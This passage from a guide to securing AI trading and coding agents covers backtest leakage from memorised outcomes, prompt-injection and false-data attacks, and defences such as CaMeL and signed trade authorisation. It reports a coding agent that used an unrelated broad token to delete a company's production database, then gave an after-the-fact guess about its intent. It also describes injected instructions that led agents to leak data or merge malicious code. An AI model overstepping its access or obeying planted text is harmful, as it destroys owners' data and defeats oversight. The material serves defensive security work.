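Before the model reads the post, software normalises the text, converting it to what a person would see by deleting invisible words and replacing look-alike letters. A cleaner that Rizvani and colleagues wrote for Cyrillic letters took less than a tenth of a second per headline and stopped all their attacks of that kind. Standard Unicode normalisation leaves Cyrillic letters as they are, so the cleaner needs its own table of look-alikes. An attacker can still get past this cleaner by writing "Goog|e" with a vertical bar, or by hiding words with a text size of zero. Of four common tools for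 collecting web pages that the researchers examined, one removed hidden text and none normalised the letters by default. Normalisation does not change the Halden post, because it is an ordinary sentence in ordinary letters.

The software then records the source: the site, the account, the time and a copy of the original page. This adds almost no delay. The model must not be able to edit the record. "Federal investigators" does not count as a source, because those words come from the post itself. None of the 15 published trading designs in Wang and Saxena's earlier survey both verified where news came from and compared it with other outlets. Even an accurate record of the source does not prove that a report is true. The false White House report came from the Associated Press's real account, and the Emulex release came from a real distributor. In Halden's case, the account is three days old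 and the post has no links.

Corroboration takes longer because the agent has to look for the same news in a feed that does not depend on the first one. By 10:08 two websites have the Halden story, but both cite the forum post, so they add no evidence. The number of outlets was equally misleading in the Emulex case. The Associated Press's wire would have been a useful second feed in 2013, because the hackers who controlled its Twitter account did not control the wire. Wang and Saxena recommend independent feeds but did not test them, and they warn that the profit from trading on news can disappear within seconds or minutes. The Associated Press corrected the hoax after five minutes, so a ten-minute wait would have avoided the loss from trading on it. The same wait would have been too short for Emulex, whose shares fell over 16 minutes.

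Some claims can also be checked against official records. American companies file important announcements with the SEC, and software can search the SEC's public database, EDGAR, in seconds. A missing filing proves little on the first day, because a company generally has four business days to report a chief executive's departure, and an arrest may not require a filing at all. Exchanges, however, publish trading halts as they happen. The exchange lists no halt for Halden and the shares are still trading, so part of the post is false. If the post were true, an agent would lose nothing by checking this first, because nobody can sell during a halt. The experiment on wording showed that attackers have a reason to include such details, and some of them are easy to check.

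If the agent still proposes a trade, ordinary code first requests the account's positions, cash and open orders from the broker and compares them with the agent's own figures. This takes one extra request. A mismatch should stop trading until someone has explained it. In *TradeTrap* the true log stayed correct throughout, so the comparison would have exposed the false holdings before the first bad order. It also catches unintentional errors. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that, after a day of false prices, still counted nine Apple shares it had already sold among its holdings. The request should go straight to the broker, since a compromised MCP server could falsify positions as easily as prices. Here the broker confirms 300 shares.

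As a last check, the software saves the Halden story in memory as unverified, with its source and an expiry time, perhaps the end of the next trading day. Without an expiry time, the agent could sell a week later because of a mildly disappointing sales report combined with the stored report of the arrest. Expiry does not slow any trade, but it may delete the first sign of something true. It also does not stop a false memory from causing immediate damage, as the forged ElizaOS history could. Payment addresses and standing instructions should therefore come from settings that only the owner can change, never from memory.

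By 10:10 other people have believed the post and the price has slipped to $19. Suppose it will fall to $15 if the story is true and return to $20 if it is false. Selling now saves $4 a share in the first case and gives up $1 in the second. If p is the probability that the story is true, and trading costs are ignored, selling pays when

4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%

A story can thus justify a sale even when it is probably false. But the $19 price already reflects a 20% probability that the story is true, since 0.2 × $15 + 0.8 × $20 = $19. The agent gains by selling only if it has reason to think the story is more likely to be true than other traders believe. The text of the post is not such a reason, because everyone has read it. The source and the absence of a trading halt suggest that the story is less likely to be true. If one in 50 such claims from new accounts turns out to be true, p is 2%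 and the agent should keep the shares. If the Associated Press reported the same story in the same words, p could be well above 20%.

If the story proves true, keeping the shares leaves the investor $1,200 worse off than selling, while selling costs $300 if it proves false. As a compromise, Wang and Saxena suggest requiring stronger evidence for larger trades, so that one unconfirmed story can move only a set fraction of the account.

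## Checking that a backtest does not contain the future

A backtest is quick to run and risks no money, so it is usually the first evidence an investor has that a trading agent works. That evidence is useful only if the agent makes each simulated decision using only information available on that date. Look-ahead leakage occurs when later information reaches the strategy, and it can make a losing strategy look profitable even when no one intends to deceive.

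### Wrong dates and memorised outcomes

Data with the wrong date can leak future information into a backtest. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar day, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with that day's 16:00 closing price, and the simulated strategy trades at a price set before the news came out. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. Matched by calendar day on 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. When Wang made each headline available to the rule at its publication minute and traded at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The 178 headlines published after the close account for most of the difference.

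Other data can also give a backtest information from the future. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so a backtest needs the numbers as first released. A list of stocks can have the same problem if it was chosen later. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest American companies, but nobody in January 2020 knew which companies would still be among the largest in 2026. Holding all 56 in equal amounts would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

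An agent that writes its own backtest can make these mistakes. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to find data on the web and test a simulated investor's strategy. The agents built the strategy the investor wanted in 25 of 120 sessions. Only 14 of those 25 backtests also kept their data within the permitted dates and avoided look-ahead, and the listed trades did not reproduce the reported returns in any of the 14.

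Future information can also enter a backtest through the model's memory. The training data of a model trained in 2025 includes text about the markets of 2022, and correct timestamps can't remove what the model learned from it. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether individual stocks had risen or fallen over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers were right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction.

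Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) measures a forecast's error as the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome gives 60% to an event that then happens, for an error of 0.4² = 0.16. If memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, it becomes 80% and the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. In general, a memory that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the error.

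### Why telling the model to forget does not work

A tester might tell the model to answer as if it were the simulated date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions on 2,226 dated American financial facts. Each option combined a value with a statement about whether the model already knew the outcome. With no date given, GPT-5 chose an "already know" option 39% of the time. When it was told to answer as of the end of the previous month, it did so 1% of the time, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Guessing would score about 27%.

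A prompt set the date as 31 December 2020 and asked GPT-5 to predict Intel's share price at the end of January. GPT-5 picked the correct value, 55.51, although its response stated that it did not know the outcome. The date instruction changes how the model describes its answer but does not remove what it learned in training.

Asking a model which facts it knows and discarding those doesn't remove all future information from a backtest either. GPT-5 still answered correctly on 75% of the facts from before its knowledge cutoff that it had marked as unknown, compared with 33% for later facts.

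### Profit Mirage and its four tests

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a model's memory inflates trading results. Its trading tests all ran on GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023, so the numbers apply to an older generation of models.

They began by running five published trading agents on the stocks of the Nasdaq-100 index in two half-years, one in 2021 and one in late 2024. The market rose by about the same amount in both, 13.8% and 13.4%. For each agent they computed

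decay = (X before − X after) ÷ X before × 100%

where X is the Sharpe ratio or the total return. Sharpe ratios fell by 51–62% and total returns by 50–72%. The paper's introduction describes returns that collapse to "a statistical zero", but these declines leave between 38% and 49% of the Sharpe ratio.

The next test altered the agents' inputs. Li and colleagues changed or deleted important events, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and altered indicators, at 30 moments for each of ten stocks. They then measured

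prediction consistency = (1/N) × Σ 1[original prediction = prediction after the change]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if not. Between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same. That looks like recitation, but the figure has no baseline. An agent that nearly always buys would also score high, and some of the changes may have given no reason to decide differently. The result also depends on what the tester alters, since false news changed most decisions of the agent that Wang and Saxena tested.

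A memory quiz followed, with 2,000 questions about prices, trends and events from January 2022 to June 2023. Its score was

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × 1[answer i is correct]

where wᵢ gives partial credit, such as half a point for a price within 3% instead of 1%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 averaged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of events. Qian and colleagues found much weaker memory in GPT-4o, which picked the right month-end share price from four options only 33% of the time. Their questions run from 1999 to 2026 and so include months after its cutoff, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

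Finally, Li and colleagues trained two small models on stock data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022, which the training had covered. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% in one and from 55% to 77% in the other. On unseen data they computed

change = (accuracy after training − accuracy before) ÷ accuracy before × 100%

and found declines of 22% and 18%. This demonstrates that memorised outcomes can look like skill. It doesn't measure how much of the GPT-4o agents' profit came from memory.

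*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) ran a similar comparison with five large technology stocks and added simple strategies that have no memory. The table shows each strategy's return minus the buy-and-hold return for the same stocks, in percentage points.

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
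| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random positions | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |

Pitinf-Large is a commercial model built to contain no knowledge from after January 2020, and its result held up, as did those of two smaller versions. But random positions also lost 10 points between the periods, so a large part of the other models' decline could have come from the market. Li and colleagues used the same two half-years, so the two studies confirm each other less strongly than they would if they covered different periods.

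### How little a falling Sharpe ratio proves

Suppose the private investor's agent has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over a half-year before its model's cutoff and 0.9 over a half-year after it. This 55% fall is in the middle of the range that *Profit Mirage* reports.

If yearly returns have a volatility of σ, the average measured over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by σ, so its own standard error is roughly

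σ/√T ÷ σ = 1/√T

This approximation ignores some smaller sources of error, such as the uncertainty in σ. For half a year, the standard error is 1/√0.5, or about 1.4, so the 95% range for the second result is 0.9 ± 2.8, from −1.9 to 3.7. The fall has a larger standard error because it compares two uncertain numbers: √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2.0. The observed fall of 1.1 is about half that. An agent whose skill had not changed would show a fall at least this large in roughly 29% of such comparisons.

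The formula gives a 95% range for the Sharpe ratio that is 2 × 1.96 × 1 = 3.9 wide after one year of trading, which matches the typical width Wang found in real runs of about that length. To distinguish a fall of 1.1 from chance at the 5% level, the investor would need more than six years of returns on each side of the cutoff, and no current model is that old.

The decline in all five agents' performance in *Profit Mirage* is better evidence of memorization than a decline in one. But the agents shared a model, a set of stocks and two half-years, so much of the chance variation in their results was also shared. Their designers may also have tuned them on older data, which produces a similar decline without any memorization by the model.

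Errors in a backtest's calculations can be larger than the effect being tested. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) withdrew their earlier claim that filtering out memorised signals improved the Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11. They had treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5, and had deducted trading costs only from the competing strategies. After the corrections, no filter performed better than using all the signals. They estimate that detecting an effect of the size they observed would take about 862 trading days of data, and they had 277.

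### What would prove more

More data would not fully solve the problem, because a model also has more legitimate knowledge of the period around its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this advantage from memorised outcomes or from skill. To illustrate this, they tested five leading models on forecasting questions that all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which testers usually interpret as leakage.

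A control model helps. The tester runs the same agent on a model whose training ended before both periods and computes

leakage = (agent before − agent after) − (control before − control after)

If the investor's agent falls by 1.1 and the control by 0.8, at most the 0.3 difference is evidence of memory. Some of the luck cancels because both versions trade on the same days. If their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error drops from 2.0 to about 0.9, which is still too large for a half-year test to show much. The control must also lose its legitimate advantage at the same rate as the agent. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control, the apparent leakage grew.

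Another clue is a sudden drop in performance exactly at the model's cutoff, because performance should decline gradually if the model relies on legitimate knowledge rather than memorised outcomes. The evidence is most convincing when models with different cutoffs each show a drop only at their own cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found this pattern for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on programming problems. On forecasting questions, four newer models showed no significant drop compared with controls from other vendors. GPT-5.5 did show one compared with forecasts that related models had made in real time.

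The investor can also test decisions instead of returns. Suppose the investor takes 100 trading days before the cutoff and 100 after, and on each replaces the news and prices with invented ones that should reverse the agent's decision. The agent keeps its original decision on 75 of the earlier days and on 50 of the later ones. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 6.6 points

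That is almost four standard errors, from the same half-years whose returns were weak evidence. The later days provide the baseline that the altered-input test in *Profit Mirage* lacked. The result is strong evidence that the agent relied on something other than its inputs, but not necessarily on remembered prices. It could have relied on stronger general priors about companies as they were in the earlier period.

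### Evidence that memory is not the whole story

Some forecasts lose little when the model has no memory of the test period. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, reports modest lookahead bias in forecasts of next-day returns from news. That result comes from ChronoBERT, a family of models each trained only on text published up to a given year. A related model, ChronoGPT-Instruct, reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while two unrestricted models reached 1.53 and 1.76. The restricted model's ratio is 54–62% of theirs, which suggests that about that share of their apparent skill was genuine. The share could be higher, since the restricted model may also be weaker for other reasons.

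A model can also remember a period without forecasting it any better. GPT-5.6 Luna recalled the stock movements of 2022 well, but Wang found that showing it the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts for that year.

Trading agents showed little evidence of skill on Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, which appeared in November 2026 and shows each headline only after its publication minute. In 91 runs of six models, no run had a significant return beyond what exposure to the market and common investing styles explained. The agents' trades did about as well as random stocks from the same sector on the same day. A good backtest may therefore result from holding shares while the market rose, rather than from memory or skill.

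### Testing the investor's agent

Before choosing a test period, the investor needs to know when the model's knowledge ends. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) estimates this cutoff by repeatedly asking a model which way the market moved in a given month, with no other information. The cutoff is the last month for which the model still tends to recall the outcome. Among seven models with an official cutoff, the measured cutoff was earlier than the official one for five, by up to eight months, the same for one, and a month later for one. A full audit of a mid-priced commercial model cost $19–30.

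The investor should start the backtest a few months after the model's stated or measured knowledge cutoff, whichever is later. A measured cutoff that falls before the stated one is a poor reason to start earlier, because a model that fails one kind of question may still answer another correctly. Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff, but Jia used different questions and found that the related Llama 3.1 70B recalled outcomes right up to its stated cutoff. The investor must also turn off web search, because some vendors enable it by default and the agent could then look up the outcome.

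The test after that date needs several runs. Wang found that two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst of the six models in 2026 was 8.7 points. Comparing each trade with random stocks from the same sector gives the investor hundreds of results to judge instead of one.

If the investor also wants to use earlier years, the software can mask names and dates. In rta-bench-1, masking replaces ticker symbols with codes and dates with day numbers, rescales prices to start at 100, and hides well-known products and people. Masking is only a partial remedy. Ren and colleagues report that models have reconstructed masked names and dates from small clues, and Roy and colleagues note that masking can remove information needed for a legitimate forecast. Jia writes that masking removes "the trigger, not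 the knowledge". A large gap between named and masked runs suggests that the model may be recalling what happened, but a small gap doesn't rule this out.

Altering the inputs tests more directly what drives the agent. The investor can invent news or attach a false date to real data. Jia attached false dates to monthly economic figures and compared how pessimistic the forecasts were for crisis months and calm ones. In all six 2026-generation models, the pessimism depended more on the false date than on the true one.

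The data pipeline needs its own test. Wang replaced every price and headline after a chosen cutoff day with random ones and replayed the model's recorded replies. Everything the agent saw up to the cutoff must stay identical, byte for byte. Any difference means that future data reached the agent. To check the test, Wang planted four kinds of leak, such as news joined by calendar day and times read four hours early. The test caught all 48 planted leaks when the cutoffs were days on which the agent made a decision. It missed every single-day leak in the 2026 runs when the cutoffs were set at fixed points in the period, because none of them fell on a decision day.

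The last check is paper trading, in which the agent receives live data and places simulated orders. Neither the pipeline nor the model can contain the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. A few months of paper trading can reveal late data, failed orders and unexpected costs, but not whether the agent is profitable, because an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs almost four years of trading before its result clearly differs from zero. Simulated orders also don't move the market, which matters little for $20,000 invested in large companies but much more for a fund. The recorded inputs and decisions can be used later to replay live decisions.

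### Removing the memory instead

Two approaches try to make the years before the cutoff usable. *FinCAD*, a method from Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, corrects the model's output while it writes. It runs the model once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out what it remembers, then combines the scores for each possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

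Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 when given the data, but at 3 and 0 from memory alone. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the preference for buying disappears. The method increases α on dates when the model is unusually confident about a stock's direction.

In tests on five small models and five large stocks, *FinCAD* cut a model's average return for 2010–2020 by up to 67.1%. For the three larger models, it left the average Sharpe ratio for 2025, after the cutoff, within 0.10 of its original value. Removing memory should produce this pattern, but nobody knows what the true return for 2010–2020 would be without memory. The method needs the model's scores for every token, which rules out most commercial services. It also requires an extra run of the model for each token generated.

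The cleaner approach is to train a model only on text from before each simulated date. Repeating this for many dates is expensive, and the openly available versions are small. Qian and colleagues tested three families with 1–1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found accuracy near chance both before and after their training cutoffs. Commercial versions such as Pitinf-Large are far bigger, but the buyer has to trust the vendor's account of the training data or audit the cutoff. A good backtest on any of these models is evidence only about that model, so the investor would have to trade with it, or with something very similar, for the result to apply.

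## Limiting what a misled or mistaken agent can do

A good backtest is evidence that an agent decides well on average, but a single action can still delete a database or spend an account's entire balance. The damage depends mostly on what the surrounding software allows the agent to do.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident online the next day. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) and *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) relay his account. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database.

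By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, and looked for a token that would let it do so. According to a summary on bubbles.town, it found one in a file unrelated to the task, and the token was meant for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production data, and the database was gone nine seconds later. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway's interface did not require confirmation or check which environment the request concerned.

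Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the request deleted a production volume immediately. Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch, the nine seconds and the token's original purpose. He also reports that when he asked the agent afterwards, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own actions is weak evidence.

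The first reports said the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them on the same volume, and that the newest surviving copy was three months old. Crane spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails. PocketOS had not arranged those copies and apparently did not know about them.

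### Controls that would have broken the chain

A narrower token is a remedy, but it has to limit what the agent can do as well as where. Railway offered tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token could be limited to one environment. A token for staging would have failed on a production volume. But these limits, as Abdelwahab describes them, mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. Someone who manages a live website's domains needs access to production, and a production token might still have deleted the volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion in either environment. Such tokens take more work to issue, and Railway concedes that its own process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

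PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but one file on the developer's machine gave access to both. An agent that works on staging should run where there are no production credentials, for example in the disposable virtual machine recommended for unknown repositories.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API did not, so the agent's request skipped a safeguard that applied to people using the website. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and the backups. A delay can't prevent an outage, and it helps only if somebody notices within two days. It also hinders a company that needs to erase leaked personal data immediately, so that case needs a separate procedure with its own approval.

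Backups should be kept in an account that the agent's credentials cannot access, and someone should regularly test restoring from them. PocketOS's three-month-old backup survived because it was stored elsewhere. If Railway had not kept its own off-site copies, PocketOS would have lost three months of data.

A dry run lists what a command would change without changing it. Here it would have listed a production volume, contradicting the guess that only staging was affected. The agent might have ignored the contradiction, so ordinary code should also check the list and refuse any staging task that touches production. Railway has a similar feature that collects changes for review before they take effect, but the agent bypassed it by calling the interface directly. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's MCP server, with its fixed list of tools, makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That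 is true only if the agent has no other route to the same account, and the PocketOS agent had one.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a simpler case, in which an assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The gym's system should have let each customer's login change only that customer's bookings. A dry run would also have shown the removal before it happened.

Payments and orders also need typed amounts, which make the unit a required part of the value, because a valid number can be in the wrong unit. Suppose the investor asks the trading agent to buy $200 of a share that costs $25, which is eight shares. If the order tool's "amount" field counts shares and the agent enters 200, the order costs $5,000, a quarter of the account. Typed amounts prevent this because "200 US dollars" and "200 shares" are different inputs and a bare 200 is an error. A simulated order would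 also reveal the mistake if ordinary code compared its cost with the $200 the investor requested. Cryptocurrency transfers need typed amounts most, because the underlying software often counts in tiny fractions of a coin and nobody can reverse a completed transfer.

### Why people approve too readily

If the agent had been required to ask for approval, someone at PocketOS could also have refused the deletion. Approval is the first control companies turn to, but people review requests less carefully as the number grows. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, call this prompt fatigue. They do not measure how often it happens with agents, but an example shows why it might. Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 4,000 is harmful. A developer who approves everything will be wrong about once in 100 working days, and almost every request they stop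 to read will be harmless.

Reading the request may not help either, if the explanation beside it is false. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies planted text that a model mistakes for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author. In one attack, three coding agents asked for approval before merging malicious code, but the reasoning they displayed came from the misled model and made the merge look safe. Automated warnings can also mislead. A checking model that compared each action with the user's request referred 14 of 108 attacks to a person, but identified the real cause in only one.

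Ordinary code should therefore generate the approval screen directly from the tool call. A person can see what to object to in "Delete volume, production, newest separate backup three months old", but not in "clean up the credential problem". The approval should cover only that exact action, so any later change requires a new approval.

To reduce the number of approval requests, Tallam and Miller propose three tiers. Reading open data needs only a basic automatic check. Changes within the user's own files need a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and irreversible or external actions need stronger approval. They write that similar schemes preserve over 90% of legitimate work while blocking all simulated attacks, but they cite a general guide to access control from NIST, the US standards institute, so the figure is not evidence about agents. Every share order would fall into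 the top tier. An investor who trades twice a week could tolerate this, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to react to news within minutes.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Approval comes after hostile text has already had a chance to influence the agent, and several designs try to remove that chance. In the simplest, the agent writes its list of actions from the owner's request alone before it opens any web pages or bug reports, so a planted instruction can't add a step. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that collects such designs. All of them make the agent less general, because some tasks require it to change course in response to what it reads.

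A fixed plan still relies on outside values, such as an address or a price, and an attacker can supply those. In Choi and colleagues' tests, attacks with false data succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 40.7% against a plan-first design.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between a privileged model, which plans and can use tools but never sees outside text, and a quarantined model, which reads the outside text but has no tools. CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), developed by researchers at Google DeepMind, adds a record of where every value came from. Willison welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after seeing very little progress for two and a half years.

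### CaMeL, from request to email

Suppose the software company asks its coding agent to tell the customer who filed bug report 88 that the bug is fixed. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism, which would work here as follows. The privileged model sees only the company's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
report = read_issue(88)
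address = ask_reader("customer's email address", report)
send_email(address, "Fixed in version 2.4")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the report without showing it to the privileged model. On the second line, it passes the report to the quarantined model, which must return only an email address. If the report contains an instruction to send the source code to a stranger, the quarantined model may well be misled. But it has no tools, and the program has no step that sends source code.

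The attacker can still try to change the address. The report might give an address the attacker controls as the customer's new one, and the program would then send the intended message to the attacker. To guard against this, CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its sources and who may read it, and any value computed from others inherits their labels. Before every tool call, a policy (a small function written by the developer) checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy might deny any email whose recipient comes from text written by a stranger.

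That policy stops the attack, but it also stops the legitimate email, because the customer's real address was in the same report. If the company has its own records, it can look the address up there instead, but many tasks have no such alternative.

### What the protection costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software, with attacks planted in the data that the tools return. Tallam and Miller give 67% as the task completion rate first reported for CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a later summary, says CaMeL stops nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Other researchers who reran the tests found a much larger loss of task performance when the strict checks were on.

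| Test | Model | Tasks completed without the checks | Tasks completed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks, CaMeL with policies off and on | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Banking tasks, CaMeL with policies off and on | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| All four kinds of task, no CaMeL and strict CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 36.5% |

The banking figures come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), and the last row comes from Choi and colleagues. There are only 16 banking tasks, each run three times, so the 95% range around 37.5% is wide, from about 11% to 64%. Still, in both studies, strict checking prevented roughly half of the work from being done.

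How much security the policies add depends on the attack. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, 5 of the 622 attacks that ran to completion succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Separating the two models had already provided nearly all the protection, because in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. Against the attacks tested, the policies removed a risk of under 1% but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

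Choi and colleagues' false-data attack is harder to stop. It succeeded in 25.0% of attempts against CaMeL without policies, because the quarantined model passed on the false values and the program used them. Ordinary policies lowered this only to 23.1%, which the researchers traced to a bug that dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. Only the strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects which steps run, stopped every attack. A buyer who wants full protection therefore has to accept the 36.5% in the table or spend time writing policies that fit the company's tasks more closely.

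CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a competing design, found it significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because the model has to write a whole program where another agent would call one tool.

CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 112 professional tasks that an agent divides among specialised agents. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures exclude the effect of policies, which Garby and colleagues measured.

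### Successors from 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent individually does not protect a team of agents. In their demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and another was to send a summary to a colleague. The summary included an instruction that had been planted in the database. The first agent had handled the instruction as data, but the second received it as part of its request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

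Across five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent was protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successes without CaMeL came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers warn that adaptive attacks have beaten every leading model tested.

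Garby and colleagues found several gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks data. For example, an untrusted value counted as trusted once it was inserted into longer text. They designed a small programming language for agents and gave computer-checked proofs that secrets cannot reach public outputs through the data flows it tracks. Their banking agent, RANDORI, runs its plan on invented data first, so that it can correct errors without seeing outside text. The planner may also mark in advance which untrusted values a task legitimately needs, such as the amount on a bill.

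With GPT-5.2 and all checks on, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks, about as many as CaMeL completed without its policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding the planner to use marked values blocks this attack, but it cut task completion from 75% to 62.5% with another model, Qwen3.7-plus.

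CaMeLoT, designed by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before any tool runs. Suppose the software company requires approval before every release. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only at the release step, after earlier steps had already made changes. CaMeLoT translates the planned program into a map of every path it could take and searches for one that reaches a release without approval. It sends any such path back to the planner as an example of what to fix. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

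Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner has to foresee whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for likely events, such as a cookie notice. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add actions to the program, but they could trigger actions it already contained. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement triggered the branch written for real notices, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

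### Letting ordinary code authorise the trade

These designs protect the choice of action, while *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) focuses on the moment a trade or payment is executed. It starts from the principle that a model may propose a transaction but never has the authority to execute it.

In the investor's case, the agent would fill in a form with fixed fields: buy, eight shares, this company, this account, valid for two minutes. Ordinary code outside the model checks the form against the investor's written permissions, the current version of the rules and any approval required. If everything fits, the code issues a signed token that contains a hash of the exact proposal, an expiry time and a number that works once. The software that talks to the broker sends the order only if

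token genuine AND hash(order) = hash in token AND time < expiry AND number unused

If a compromised tool changes an order from ten shares to 1,000 on the way to the broker, the hash no longer matches and the order fails. A repeated order fails because its number has already been used. These checks would not necessarily have prevented the eight duplicate orders described earlier. An agent that submits a new proposal after each lost connection gets a new token each time, unless the code also checks which orders are already open.

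The record includes the agent's stated reasons, but they do not affect the decision. A related proposal, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), lets the agent's permissions shrink and recover as conditions change. The permissions can never exceed a ceiling the owner has declared, and only the owner can raise the ceiling.

Gong and colleagues compared three versions of the software on 36 attacks and eight valid transactions.

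| Version | Attacks accepted | Valid transactions accepted |
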